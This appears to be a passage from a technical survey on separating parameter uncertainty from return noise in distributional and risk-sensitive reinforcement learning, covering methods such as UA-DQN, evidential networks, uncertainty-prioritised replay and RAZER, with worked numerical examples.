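In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) argue that the variance of the learned quantiles is a poor measure of return noise where data are scarce. They propose comparing several networks, which should agree on the spread of returns only where data are plentiful.

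### Confusing beliefs with outcomes

Distributional and Bayesian agents are easy to confuse because both work with probability distributions. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. A Bayesian agent's posterior is its belief about the chance of heads given the tosses so far, and it narrows around one half as the agent sees more tosses. A distributional agent learns the distribution of the outcomes themselves, half 0 and half 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 however many tosses the agent sees.

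Osband and colleagues prove a lemma about an agent that uses the distribution of outcomes as if it were a posterior. The agent chooses between a fair coin flip for a reward of 0 or 1 and a sure reward of 1 − ε, where ε is less than a half. It already knows these odds exactly. It explores by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw.

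Used correctly, the rule always picks the sure reward, because the agent is certain that the coin flip is worth 0.5. If the agent draws from the return distribution instead, the coin flip comes up as 1 half the time and beats the sure reward. Each such choice loses ½ − ε on average, so over T steps the expected loss is at least

½(½ − ε)T

With ε at 0.01, that is 245 points over 1,000 steps. More experience doesn't help, because the agent had nothing left to learn.

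Osband and colleagues add that the opposite mistake can be just as damaging for a risk-sensitive agent. If the agent penalised its uncertainty about the mean instead of the spread of returns, its caution would vanish with experience, even though its designers meant it to last.

### Splitting the variance

Clements and colleagues start from a set of networks that all fit the data reasonably well, weighted by how plausible each one is. Let yᵢ(θ) be the return that network θ predicts at quantile i. Let ȳᵢ be the average of that prediction over all the networks, and let m be the average over all networks and quantiles. Each prediction's distance from m then has two parts:

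yᵢ(θ) − m = [yᵢ(θ) − ȳᵢ] + [ȳᵢ − m]

The total variance is the average square of the left-hand side. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. For any one quantile, the second bracket is the same for every network and the first averages to zero over the networks, so the product averages to zero too. This leaves

total variance = meanᵢ(Var_θ[yᵢ(θ)]) + Varᵢ(ȳᵢ)

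The first term is the epistemic uncertainty, which is the variance across networks, averaged over the quantiles. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variance across the quantiles after each quantile is averaged over the networks.

Suppose that only two networks, A and B, fit the data, and that they are equally plausible:

| | Low quantile | Middle quantile | High quantile | Mean | Variance |
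|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −3 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 38 |
| Network B | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

The aleatoric uncertainty is 24, the variance of the bottom row. Each network's prediction differs from the average by 3 at the low and middle quantiles, and the networks agree at the high quantile. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6. The variance of all six predictions is 30, the sum of these two uncertainties.

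An agent that relied on one network would estimate the variance due to chance as 38 or 14, depending on the network. The average of these is 26, which is 2 too high. Clements and colleagues prove that, on average, a single network's variance is never too low, and is too high whenever the networks disagree about the shape of the distribution. If B were A with the same amount added to every quantile, both would have the same variance and the average would not be too high.

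### Estimating the split from two networks

Averaging over every plausible network is impractical, so Clements and colleagues draw two at random and use

epistemic ≈ ½ meanᵢ([yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B)]²)

aleatoric ≈ Covᵢ(yᵢ(A), yᵢ(B))

At each quantile, the agent subtracts each network's mean from its estimate and multiplies the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. Patterns that appear in both networks raise the covariance, while errors found in only one average out over many draws.

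For A and B, these formulas give an epistemic estimate of 12 and an aleatoric estimate of 22, instead of 6 and 24. The formulas are still right on average over random draws. If the agent draws twice from A and B, it gets the same network both times in half of all cases, and the epistemic estimate is 0 and the aleatoric estimate is 38 or 14, depending on the network. In the other half, the estimates are 12 and 22. The averages over all cases are exactly 6 and 24.

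The estimate of parameter uncertainty from any one pair of networks can still be far off. The estimates become more precise as the number of quantiles grows, but the proof assumes that the network's outputs are uncorrelated. If both networks overestimate every quantile, their outputs agree and the agent underestimates its parameter uncertainty. In a small prediction task, Clements and colleagues found strongly correlated outputs and poor uncertainty estimates with 10 neurons per layer. With 100, the estimates came close to those from an ensemble of 20 separate networks.

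### UA-DQN on a windy cliff

Their agent, UA-DQN, extends QR-DQN. One network learns the return distributions as usual, and two auxiliary networks learn from the same targets to provide the uncertainty estimates. To choose an action, the agent does the following for each option:

1. It takes the mean μ of the main network's quantiles.
2. It subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation.
3. It draws a random score from a bell curve centred on the result, with a variance of β times the epistemic variance.

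It then takes the action with the highest score. The number λ sets the agent's aversion to chance, and β sets how much it explores. Chance always counts against an action, whereas ignorance makes its score more variable, so an unfamiliar action sometimes wins and the agent learns about it. (A later section covers exploration rules that treat the two uncertainties in opposite ways.)

Clements and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of two rows and five columns with a cliff along one side. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The short path runs along the ledge, where the wind has a 5 percent chance at each step of blowing the agent off and restarting the environment. This path returns 4.8 on average, while the path away from the ledge always returns 4.

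With λ at 0.5, an agent with accurate estimates should take the safe path if the standard deviation of the risky one is above 1.6, because the penalty then exceeds the 0.8 difference in means. The researchers compared four agents that differed only in how they chose actions, and trained each with 30 random seeds:

- QR-DQN fell most often. It took the risky path, and it also explored by occasionally acting at random.
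- UA-DQN with λ at 0 also took the risky path, but it fell only because of the wind.
- UA-DQN with λ at 0.5 and a single network's variance as its measure of chance learned the safe path, but slowly.
- UA-DQN with λ at 0.5 and the two-network estimate learned the safe path sooner and fell least.

The third agent fell more often than the fourth because it overestimated the role of chance and so took longer to identify the safe path. Much of the delay probably came from overestimating the randomness of the safe path itself. If the agent wrongly gives that path a standard deviation of 3, it will avoid the risky path only when it estimates that path's standard deviation to be above 4.6, rather than 1.6. A biased measure of risk can therefore make a risk-averse agent less safe by making the safe option look dangerous.

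Both risk-averse agents ended up on the safe path. The better estimate reduced accidents during learning but didn't change the final policy, as expected with only ten squares that the agent can visit any number of times. Separating return noise from parameter uncertainty matters more for lasting caution in tasks too large for the agent to visit every state repeatedly.

Clements and colleagues also ran UA-DQN on five simplified Atari games, but with λ set to 0, so the games tested exploration, not caution. UA-DQN scored significantly higher than QR-DQN. Even at the end of training, 10 to 20 percent of its actions differed from the ones it ranked best, so its estimates of parameter uncertainty had not yet fallen to zero.

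*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise et al., 2021) applied the same split to hospital records of patients with sepsis. The agent recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour period. Its model had 752 patient states and 25 possible treatments. The epistemic estimate was mostly low in frequently visited states, and high values appeared only in less visited ones. In a separate grid, the researchers hid 99 percent of the data about one square, and the estimate was highest there.

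Festor and colleagues suggest showing doctors both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimate. Doctors would then know to give the recommendation little weight when the epistemic estimate is high, and to watch the patient closely when the aleatoric estimate is high. The researchers did not test whether doctors make better decisions with this information.

### Ignorance beyond the next step

The mathematics above assumes that the networks learn from complete returns. UA-DQN, like most such agents, learns from the next reward plus its own estimate of later rewards. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that UA-DQN's epistemic estimate therefore covers only one step. They still consider it useful for exploration because it identifies actions the agent has rarely tried.

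The limitation is more serious for a cautious agent. Suppose it learns from old records in which one action appears thousands of times, always with a reward of 1, but the action it would take next hardly appears. That next action always returns 4, but the main network predicts −3, 3 and 12 for it. With γ at 0.9, the targets for the first action are −1.7, 3.7 and 11.8. Both auxiliary networks have enough examples to learn these targets well, so they agree. The agent therefore estimates that its epistemic uncertainty is near zero and that the aleatoric standard deviation is about 5.5. In fact, the return is fixed, so the aleatoric standard deviation is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

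Osband and colleagues prove a related result about some Bayesian methods. Suppose one state always leads to another, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The agent should then be equally uncertain about both states' values. But if it treats the two values as independent and trains the first to match the second by minimising the squared error, its uncertainty about the first falls to zero.

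In their own agent, each network in an ensemble learns from targets that it computed itself, so networks that disagree about a later state also disagree about the states leading to it. Each network's output also includes a fixed random function that training can't change. Without this function, an ensemble trained only on rewards of zero may predict zero everywhere and show almost no uncertainty about states the agent has never visited. The agent learns only mean returns, so it measures parameter uncertainty but not return noise.

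### Other ways to separate the two

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN and compared them on three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains and rise when the agent meets something unfamiliar.

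Dropout switches off random parts of a network and uses the variation in its predictions to measure parameter uncertainty. Osband and colleagues had already proved that copying every observation a thousand times leaves this variation unchanged, so the agent can't distinguish a little evidence from a lot. Deep kernel learning uses a single network instead of the ensemble's separately trained ones. It estimates uncertainty from how far a state is from the training data, but doesn't separate this uncertainty from return noise.

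The fourth method, an evidential network, also needs only one network. It estimates the amount of evidence, n, that the training data contain about situations like the present one, and mixes its prediction with a deliberately vague starting belief. The starting belief counts as one observation, so its weight is 1/(1 + n), which falls from 100 percent when there is no relevant evidence to 1 percent when n is 99.

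The evidential network's epistemic estimate fell during training, while the other methods' estimates rose or did not settle. When the researchers replaced the agent's observations with random noise, the evidential network and deep kernel learning reliably detected the change, but dropout and the ensemble did poorly.

These results complicate the argument that caution about ignorance fades, because it fades only if the agent's measure of its ignorance shrinks. An agent that penalised a dropout or ensemble estimate like these might stay cautious indefinitely without good reason, and an observer could mistake this for a lasting aversion to chance. The ensemble result may not apply to every ensemble, since Charpentier and colleagues did not use the fixed random functions that Osband and colleagues recommend.

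The evidential network has a different weakness for a risk-averse agent. It models chance with a bell curve, which can't represent a rare, large loss. At level 0.1, a bell curve with the running gamble's mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of −8.8, while the gamble's true CVaR is −20.

Charpentier and colleagues' ensemble also divides the variance differently from UA-DQN. It treats the average variance within each network as chance, and the variance of the networks' means as ignorance. In the example with networks A and B, this gives 26 for chance and 4 for ignorance, instead of 24 and 6, with the total still 30. The figures differ because the ensemble counts doubt about the shape of the distribution as chance, while UA-DQN counts it as ignorance. The difference disappears when the networks agree.

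Some researchers separate the uncertainties in a learned model of the environment instead of in the returns. In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues did this with latent variables, which act as extra random inputs to the network. Varying the random input while keeping the weights fixed shows how much of the variation comes from chance, and varying the weights shows how much comes from ignorance. Clements and colleagues object that an agent usually can't tell how uncertain a policy's return is from uncertainty about the next state. An agent could be very unsure which state comes next and still know that every candidate is equally good.

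Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, question whether an agent should estimate the uncertainties separately. They argue that adding the two estimates understates the effect of ignorance and leads to excessive risk-taking. Their agent holds a belief about the parameters of its return distribution, combines this belief with the distribution, and subtracts the variance of the combined distribution from its mean. It earned more reward on two Atari games and a driving simulation than three other agents, which respectively considered only ignorance, only chance, and a weighted sum of the two. The agent that considered only ignorance did particularly badly at driving. But the four agents also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show that combining the uncertainties caused the improvement.

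The variances add up exactly, as the derivation above shows, but CVaR can't be split the same way. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to two models of the running gamble, one with a 0.05 probability of loss and the other with 0.15. CVaR at level 0.1 is −5 under the first model and −20 under the second, for an average of −12.5. If the agent first combines the models into a single distribution, the probability of a loss is 0.1 and CVaR is −20. An agent sensitive to the lower tail therefore has to choose whether to combine its models before or after computing CVaR, as well as how to estimate them.

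### Choosing which memories to replay

Recent work uses the split between return noise and parameter uncertainty to guide learning as well as to choose actions. DQN and its descendants store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. In prioritised replay, the agent most often replays the steps where its prediction was furthest from the target. But a random outcome keeps producing large errors even after the agent has learned all it can about it.

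Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, set the priority of each step to

½ log(1 + E/A)

where E is an estimate of ignorance and A is the aleatoric variance from UA-DQN's split. The formula comes from a simple Bayesian case, in which it equals the information that one more observation provides about an unknown mean. If E is 6, the priority is 0.11 when A is 24 and 0.69 when A is 2. The agent learns more from the less noisy step, although it is equally ignorant about both.

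E is the epistemic variance plus the squared distance between the target and the average prediction. The squared distance raises E when the networks all agree but are wrong. It also adds some return noise to E, because a single target is random. An agent that knows the running gamble's mean is 7 would still see targets of 10 and −20, and the squared distance would average 81, the variance of the gamble. Dividing E by A stops this noise from favouring noisy steps, but E can't serve as a measure of ignorance that fades with learning.

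In a test with five options that all had an average reward of 2 but different amounts of noise, ordinary prioritised replay sampled the noisiest option too often. The new rule estimated the rewards more accurately, and did about as well as a rule that was given the true size of each error.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues then tried the method on 57 Atari games, using an ensemble of ten QR-DQN outputs that shared most of one network. Its median score was higher than that of an otherwise identical ensemble with ordinary prioritised replay. Using E alone as the priority worked less well than the full formula, so the estimate of chance contributed to the result. Training took about 162 hours, compared with 149 for plain QR-DQN. Each game had only three runs, and the researchers had tuned some of the method's settings on five of the games.

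The agents in these tests maximised the mean return, and the new priority may suit a risk-averse agent less well. A rare, large loss makes an action's returns noisy, so this rule would replay the action less often, even though a risk-averse agent most needs accurate estimates of the lower tail.

### When to ask for help

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of uncertainty to decide when a learning driver should get help from an expert. The agent, an ensemble version of IQN that judged actions by CVaR, had to drive a simulated car across junctions without traffic lights. The expert was the simulator's rule-based driver, which had access to every vehicle's position.

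The agent measured parameter uncertainty by how much the ensemble's CVaR estimates differed, averaged over all actions. It measured return noise by the variance of the lower quantiles for the action it was about to take. If either figure was high compared with recent values, the expert took over for five steps, and the agent then had to drive alone for at least five steps. Expert help was available for at most half of the training steps and never during testing.

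| Method | Success in moderate traffic | Success in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IQN without advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Advice for one step at a time | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for five steps at a time | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps, with a larger advice budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Longer spells of advice helped, perhaps because they showed the agent a whole manoeuvre. The agent did worse with help available for three-quarters of training than with no help at all, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. Each figure comes from only three trained agents, and results for the same method typically varied by about 3 to 6 percentage points. The researchers didn't test an agent that used only one of the two uncertainties, so it is unclear how much separating them contributed.

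The agent requests help when its uncertainty exceeds a set percentile of its own recent values. If the threshold is the 90th percentile and the distribution of those values has stopped changing, about one step in ten will exceed it, however little the agent has left to learn. Caution about ignorance normally fades as an agent learns, but under this rule the requests continue.

Abouelazm and colleagues also tried using the estimate of chance as an emergency brake after training. The car slowed to a stop whenever the estimate exceeded a fixed threshold, set at the 90th percentile of values from a separate set of drives. In moderate traffic, this raised the success rate from 73.5 to about 76 percent, a small gain given how much the results varied. Unlike the requests for help, the brake would keep working as long as the car drove. Whether it responds to real chance or to gaps in the car's training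 depends on how well the network has separated the two. Later audits of such estimates have examined this separation.

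## Seeking the unknown while avoiding the random

An agent that estimates ignorance and chance separately can treat them in opposite ways. Trying an unfamiliar action teaches it something, so it has a reason to seek such actions out. Repeating a random action doesn't make the outcome any less random. The simplest rule that combines the two attitudes gives each action the score

estimated mean + b × epistemic standard deviation − λ × aleatoric standard deviation

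and picks the action with the highest score. The number b sets how strongly the agent seeks the unknown, and λ sets how strongly it avoids chance. UA-DQN uses a randomised version of this rule.

### The rule on the running gamble

Suppose b is 2, λ is 0.5, and the agent already knows that the safe action returns 4. The gamble has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. After n plays, the epistemic standard deviation of its mean is 9/√n. If the estimates are about right, the gamble scores 7 + 18/√n − 4.5, or 2.5 + 18/√n.

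| Plays so far | Bonus for ignorance | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.0 | 8.5 | gamble |
| 36 | 3.0 | 5.5 | gamble |
| 144 | 1.5 | 4.0 | tie |
| 900 | 0.6 | 3.1 | safe |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.7 | safe |

The agent gambles until it has recorded 144 plays, about 14 of which end in a loss of 20, and then always chooses the safe action. The agent that subtracted two standard errors did the reverse.

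An agent that subtracted both terms would score the gamble at 2.5 − 18/√n. It would never play, and would reach the same final policy without any losses. But it can also reject a better action. Suppose another action has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so that its long-run score is 5.5. If the agent knows the standard deviation and has tried the action once, with a return of 6, it scores the action at 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 and goes back to the safe action, which scores 4. A second return of 6 would have raised the score to about 4.1.

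### Why a bonus on total spread fails

The whole spread that a distributional agent learns can be a poor exploration bonus, even though it includes some ignorance early in training. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample with ten options that pay random rewards. The options' mean rewards were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best option's rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other nine had a standard deviation of 5.

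Suppose the agent adds one standard deviation to each option's mean. As it learns, the spread due to ignorance disappears, but the noisy options keep a bonus of 5 while the best option keeps a bonus of 1. The best of ten such means is about 1.5 on average, which is rarely enough to make up the difference. The agent therefore keeps choosing a noisy, inferior option even after it has learned every reward distribution perfectly. Osband and colleagues' lemma describes the same mistake of treating a distribution of outcomes as a belief.

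To stop the agent from seeking out noise forever, Mavrin and colleagues multiply the spread by c√(log t/t), where t is the number of steps so far. In their Atari experiments c was 50, so the multiplier was about 1.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.06 after 10 million, when training ended. This doesn't separate ignorance from chance, because the multiplier depends only on the total number of steps. An action the agent has tried twice loses its bonus as quickly as one it has tried a million times. Once the bonus has gone, the agent maximises the mean.

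They also measure the spread only above the median, because high possible returns are a better reason to explore than low ones. The running gamble then gets no bonus, since its median and all its higher quantiles are +10. With ten quantiles, a mirror-image gamble that returns −10 nine times in ten and +20 otherwise would get a bonus of 6.7 before the decay.

Across 49 Atari games, the method collected an average of 483 percent more reward during training than QR-DQN. That average includes a very large gain in Venture, where keeping the multiplier constant made the agent perform much worse.

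Mavrin and colleagues then trained a simulated car in the same way and added caution only at test time. They compared choosing actions by the mean with choosing them by the 0.1 quantile, over 1,000 drives each:

| | Mean | 0.1 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (km) | 98.7 | 104.7 |
| Km per entry into the opposite lane | 1.35 | 4.55 |
| Km per collision with a pedestrian | 16.4 | 52.3 |
| Km per collision with a fixed object | 3.5 | no collisions |
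| Km per collision with a car | 1.53 | 0.70 |

They conclude that the cautious choice improved safety on almost every measure. But collisions with cars were so common that, by these figures, total collisions rose from about 98 to about 152. The average collision with another car was less than half as violent, so it is debatable which driver was safer.

### Noise as a poor teacher

Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discount noisy actions for a different reason, which is that the agent learns less from each try. Their agent picks the action with the lowest value of

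Δ²/I, where I = log(1 + σ²/ρ²)

Here Δ is the estimated regret, the return the agent might give up by choosing this action. It equals the highest plausible mean return of any action minus the lowest plausible mean return of this one. The information gain I depends on the epistemic variance σ² and the return variance ρ². Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' rule for replaying memories has the same form.

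After nine plays, the running gamble has an estimated mean of 7 and an epistemic standard deviation of 3. Suppose a quieter action, whose returns have a standard deviation of 3, has the same two estimates after one play. If plausible means lie within one epistemic standard deviation of the estimate, each action's mean could be anywhere from 4 to 10, so Δ is 6 and Δ² is 36. The gamble's information gain is log(1 + 9/81), or 0.105, so its ratio is 342. The quieter action's information gain is log 2, or 0.69, so its ratio is only 52, and the agent tries it. The safe action also has a regret of 6, but the agent has nothing left to learn about it, so its ratio is practically infinite.

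This discount doesn't make the agent risk-averse. If the gamble and the safe action were the only options, the agent would gamble, and Nikolov and colleagues evaluated their agents by the policy with the highest estimated mean. They also divided each action's return variance by the average over all actions and set a minimum of 0.25 for the result, partly to keep the agent from favoring too strongly the actions that seemed to have no noise.

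On 55 Atari games, a version that assumed the same noise for every action had a median score of 187 percent of the human reference, while a version that estimated the noise with C51 scored 253 percent. The C51 part did not train the network's shared image-processing layers, so the improvement probably came from better exploration. Estimating noise can therefore help an agent learn even when the agent is not averse to risk.

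### Optimism about the lower tail

Keramati and colleagues wanted an agent that learns a risk-averse policy quickly, so they put the optimism into the return distribution itself. For each state and action, their method works as follows:

1. The agent draws the cumulative distribution F(x), the fraction of returns at or below each value x. After n independent returns, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts a confidence band around this curve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of it everywhere. For δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 after 100 returns and 0.0136 after 10,000.
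2. It lowers the curve by c/√n, but never below zero, at every value short of the highest possible return. This takes probability away from the worst outcomes and gives it to the best possible one.
3. It computes CVaR from the lowered curve and picks the action with the highest result. It also uses the lowered curve in its backups, so optimism about a later state spreads to the states that lead there.

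Suppose the agent uses CVaR at level 0.25, c is 0.5, and the highest possible return is 10. The gamble in the running example has a true CVaR of −2. After 25 plays, the curve drops by 0.1, which removes the whole probability of a loss, so the gamble scores 10. After 100 plays, the drop is 0.05, so half of the loss probability remains and the gamble scores 4, the same as the safe action. After 10,000 plays, it scores −1.4. As under the combined rule, the agent gambles at first and stops once it has learned the odds.

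The optimism theorem covers a fixed policy in a task with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the agent has estimated a model from a fixed dataset and applies the optimistic backup repeatedly. If c is large enough, the resulting CVaR is at least as high as the policy's true CVaR for all states, actions and risk levels simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The required c grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and actions. Keramati and colleagues also prove that the backups still converge when the curve is lowered.

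The theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes its policy as it learns. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) later applied a similar operator to exponential utility and proved that the learning agent's estimates stay optimistic, again with high probability.

Keramati and colleagues tested their optimistic agent in three simulators. The first was a chain of 25 states in which a machine grows older. Replacing the machine ends the episode, at an average cost that falls from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. In the last state, keeping the machine costs only 8 on average, but the cost varies much more. The best policy for CVaR at level 0.25 is to replace the machine in that state, while an agent that maximises the mean never replaces it. An agent that chose at random would reach the last state about once in 17 million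 episodes, so it could hardly learn this policy. The optimistic agent quickly reached the best CVaR.

In the HIV simulator, the agent chose among four drug combinations for each of 50 periods of 20 days. The original simulator was deterministic, so Keramati and colleagues made the drugs' effectiveness random. The optimistic agent clearly outperformed both IQN and a version of itself that explored by occasionally acting at random.

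In the diabetes simulator, the agent chose insulin doses after meals. The researchers tuned it on one simulated adult and tested it on three others. They also counted how often a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low while the agent was still learning:

| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% of episodes | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
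| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism roughly halved the number of dangerous episodes compared with an agent that sometimes picks doses at random, because the optimistic agent found a safe policy sooner. The comparison does not include an agent that keeps to a dose it knows to be safe. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

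### Planning with an ensemble of models

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) applies the combined rule to planning in a method called RAZER. The agent trains several neural networks (five in one of the tests), each of which predicts a bell curve for the next state. To choose an action, the agent samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and repeatedly draws new sequences close to the best ones. It then takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.

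RAZER adds up three terms besides the expected cost of the task:

- a penalty for chance, based on the variance that the networks predict;
- a bonus for ignorance, based on how much the networks disagree when they all start from the same average state;
- a large penalty whenever the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a set limit δ.

The safety limit counts both kinds of uncertainty, so the bonus may draw the agent towards an unfamiliar area, but not if the models predict too high a chance of harm there. This protection depends on the accuracy of the models, which are least reliable in unfamiliar areas. RAZER also penalises variation in the next state rather than in the return, so it may avoid randomness that does not affect the result.

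In one test, a simulated agent in a maze had to cross a pool of lava by one of three bridges. The longest had walls, a shorter one had none, and on the shortest a random wind could blow the agent off. PETS, a planner that minimises the average predicted cost, found a route over the bridge without walls and stopped exploring. RAZER, with its bonus for seeking the unknown, visited much more of the maze. Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same model, trained on data from such exploration. PETS reached the goal in 58 percent of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. Increasing RAZER's penalty for randomness raised its success rate to as high as 96 percent, but very large penalties made it so cautious that it barely moved.

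Because both planners used the same model, the improvement came from the penalty and not from better data. But the experiment measured success after exploration, so it doesn't show how many falls occurred during it.

In another test, a robot arm had to move a box across a table where noise on one side loosened its grip. RAZER slid the box through the noisy part before lifting it, and dropped it in fewer than 20 percent of runs even under considerable noise. A four-legged robot that had to lean over a fragile object almost always kept out of the forbidden area, though its movements were slightly less accurate. In both tests the planner used copies of the true simulator instead of learned models, so there were no gaps in its knowledge to explore. The results are therefore evidence for the penalty and the safety limit, but not for the bonus.

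### Agents that avoid both

The Bayesian agent of Rigter and colleagues, which applies CVaR to its total return while it is still learning the model, makes no exception for ignorance. One of their experiments is a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but its initial belief puts the average chance at 10 in 11. The researchers drew a new chance of winning for each of 2,000 games:

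| Agent | Average final money | Average in the worst 20% | Average in the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the mean | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| CVaR at level 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The most cautious agent almost never bet. It could have learned a lot from a single bet of 1, because it believed the game was probably one that it would nearly always win or nearly always lose. But it expected to lose that bet 9 percent of the time. If it stopped after a loss, the worst 3 percent of games would all end at 9, which is less than the 10 it was sure to keep by not betting. Any winnings after a successful bet don't count, because those games are outside the worst 3 percent. Strong aversion to both uncertainties can therefore stop an agent from making even a small bet to learn about the game.

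The milder agent, at level 0.2, did bet and kept most of the average winnings. Aversion to both the unknown and the random doesn't always prevent learning, since this agent plans ahead and accounts for how useful information will be later.

In offline learning, where the agent learns from existing records and can't collect more, a bonus for ignorance makes little sense. It would push the policy towards actions that the records don't cover, where the agent's model may predict large rewards by mistake and no later experience can correct it. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) propose 1R2R, an agent that handles both this problem and the risk from a random environment with a single risk measure. It trains several models on the records, samples possible next states from them, makes the worse states more likely, and trains its policy on the result. The sampled states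 vary more when the models disagree or when the environment is random, so both kinds of uncertainty lower an action's score.

For normal distributions, the combined standard deviation is √(σ_A² + σ_E²), where σ_A measures chance and σ_E measures ignorance. If the value of the next state rises by one unit for each unit of the state, CVaR at level 0.1 is the mean minus 1.755 times this standard deviation. With a σ_A of 3 and a σ_E of 4, the penalty is 8.8, and it stays the same if the two values are swapped. A σ_E of 3 adds 5.3 to the penalty when σ_A is 0, but only 0.9 when σ_A is 9. The agent is therefore least sensitive to its ignorance about noisy actions.

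Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on a currency exchange task using data from a random policy. Its pessimistic reweighting raised the average result in the worst tenth of runs from 31.4 to 64.0, but lowered the overall average from 99.7 to 78.8. In an offline version of the HIV simulator, the reweighting raised the worst-tenth average from 41.2 to 53.9 and also raised the overall average. But RAMBO, which is pessimistic about errors in its model and otherwise maximises the mean, had a worst-tenth average of 52.5, so much of the benefit there may have come from caution about model errors. On robot tasks without randomness, removing the reweighting made training worse or unstable for many data sets.

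A single setting controls how strongly 1R2R avoids both uncertainties. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that separate settings might matter if the agent estimates one uncertainty badly.

### When to be bold about ignorance

If the agent eventually gets enough data about every action, a bonus for ignorance and a penalty on it both shrink to zero, leaving the same aversion to randomness. The choice between them affects how the agent behaves before then and whether it ever gets that data.

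Optimism is the better choice when the agent can recover from mistakes and will use what it learns many times. In the running gamble, exploration leads to only 14 or so losses, and the gamble's higher mean more than makes up for them on average. If a loss were irreversible, exploring this way would make no sense. The chance of getting through 144 plays without a loss is less than one in a million, and even ten plays would include a loss about 65 percent of the time. Aversion to both the unknown and the random is then the better starting point. *SHAPO* (2026) takes a similar approach to safe exploration, with a learning rule that is pessimistic about the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's own policy.

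A pessimistic agent may never collect the data that would show an action to be safe. If a simulator can supply that data, the designer can give the agent an exploration bonus in the simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and remove the bonus before the agent acts in the real world. The agent's safety then depends on whether the simulator includes the dangers that matter.

But pessimism doesn't always reduce exploration. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Jared Markowitz (2022) reports that giving moderately more weight to an agent's bad episodes improved its exploration in six simulated safety tasks. When training set no limit on harmful events, the extra weight also reduced those events while raising total reward. An agent that focuses on its failures may have to try something new to correct them, but it can only do this if it survives them.

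Caution depends on expectations as well as attitudes to risk. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen, Dayan and Langdon (2025) model how mice approach unfamiliar things that may bring food or danger. In their model, mice can differ in how much threat they expect and in how strongly they avoid the worst outcomes. The betting agent's refusal also depended on both. If it had expected to lose the first bet much less than 3 percent of the time, a trial bet could have been worthwhile even at its strict risk level.

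Errors in the estimate of ignorance affect the two designs in opposite ways. If the estimate fails to fall with training, as some did in Charpentier and colleagues' comparison, the agent is needlessly timid under a penalty but reckless under a bonus. With b at 2 and λ at 0.5, an epistemic estimate that stayed above 0.75 for the gamble in the running example would keep the bonus above 1.5, and the agent would go on gambling forever despite its aversion to chance.

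## Whether measured return noise is irreducible chance

Lasting caution depends on return noise that more data can't remove. Whether noise is irreducible in this sense depends on what the agent observes and how it models its task. The spread of returns that a trained network predicts may also have little to do with chance.

### A gamble decided by a shuffled deck

Suppose a shuffled deck of nine white cards and one black card decides the gamble in the running example. The gamble returns +10 if the top card is white and −20 if it is black. For an agent that can't see the card, the return has a variance of 81 no matter how often it plays. An agent that watched the shuffle knows the top card. It gambles when the card is white and takes the safe 4 when it is black, so it always knows its next return and averages 9.4.

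Imperfect information removes part of the noise. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm before every loss and before one gain in nine. The alarm then sounds on a fifth of the plays, and half of those are losses. Without an alarm, the gamble always returns +10. With an alarm, it has a mean of −5 and a variance of 225, so the average remaining variance is 0.2 × 225 = 45. The other 36 is now predictable from the alarm.

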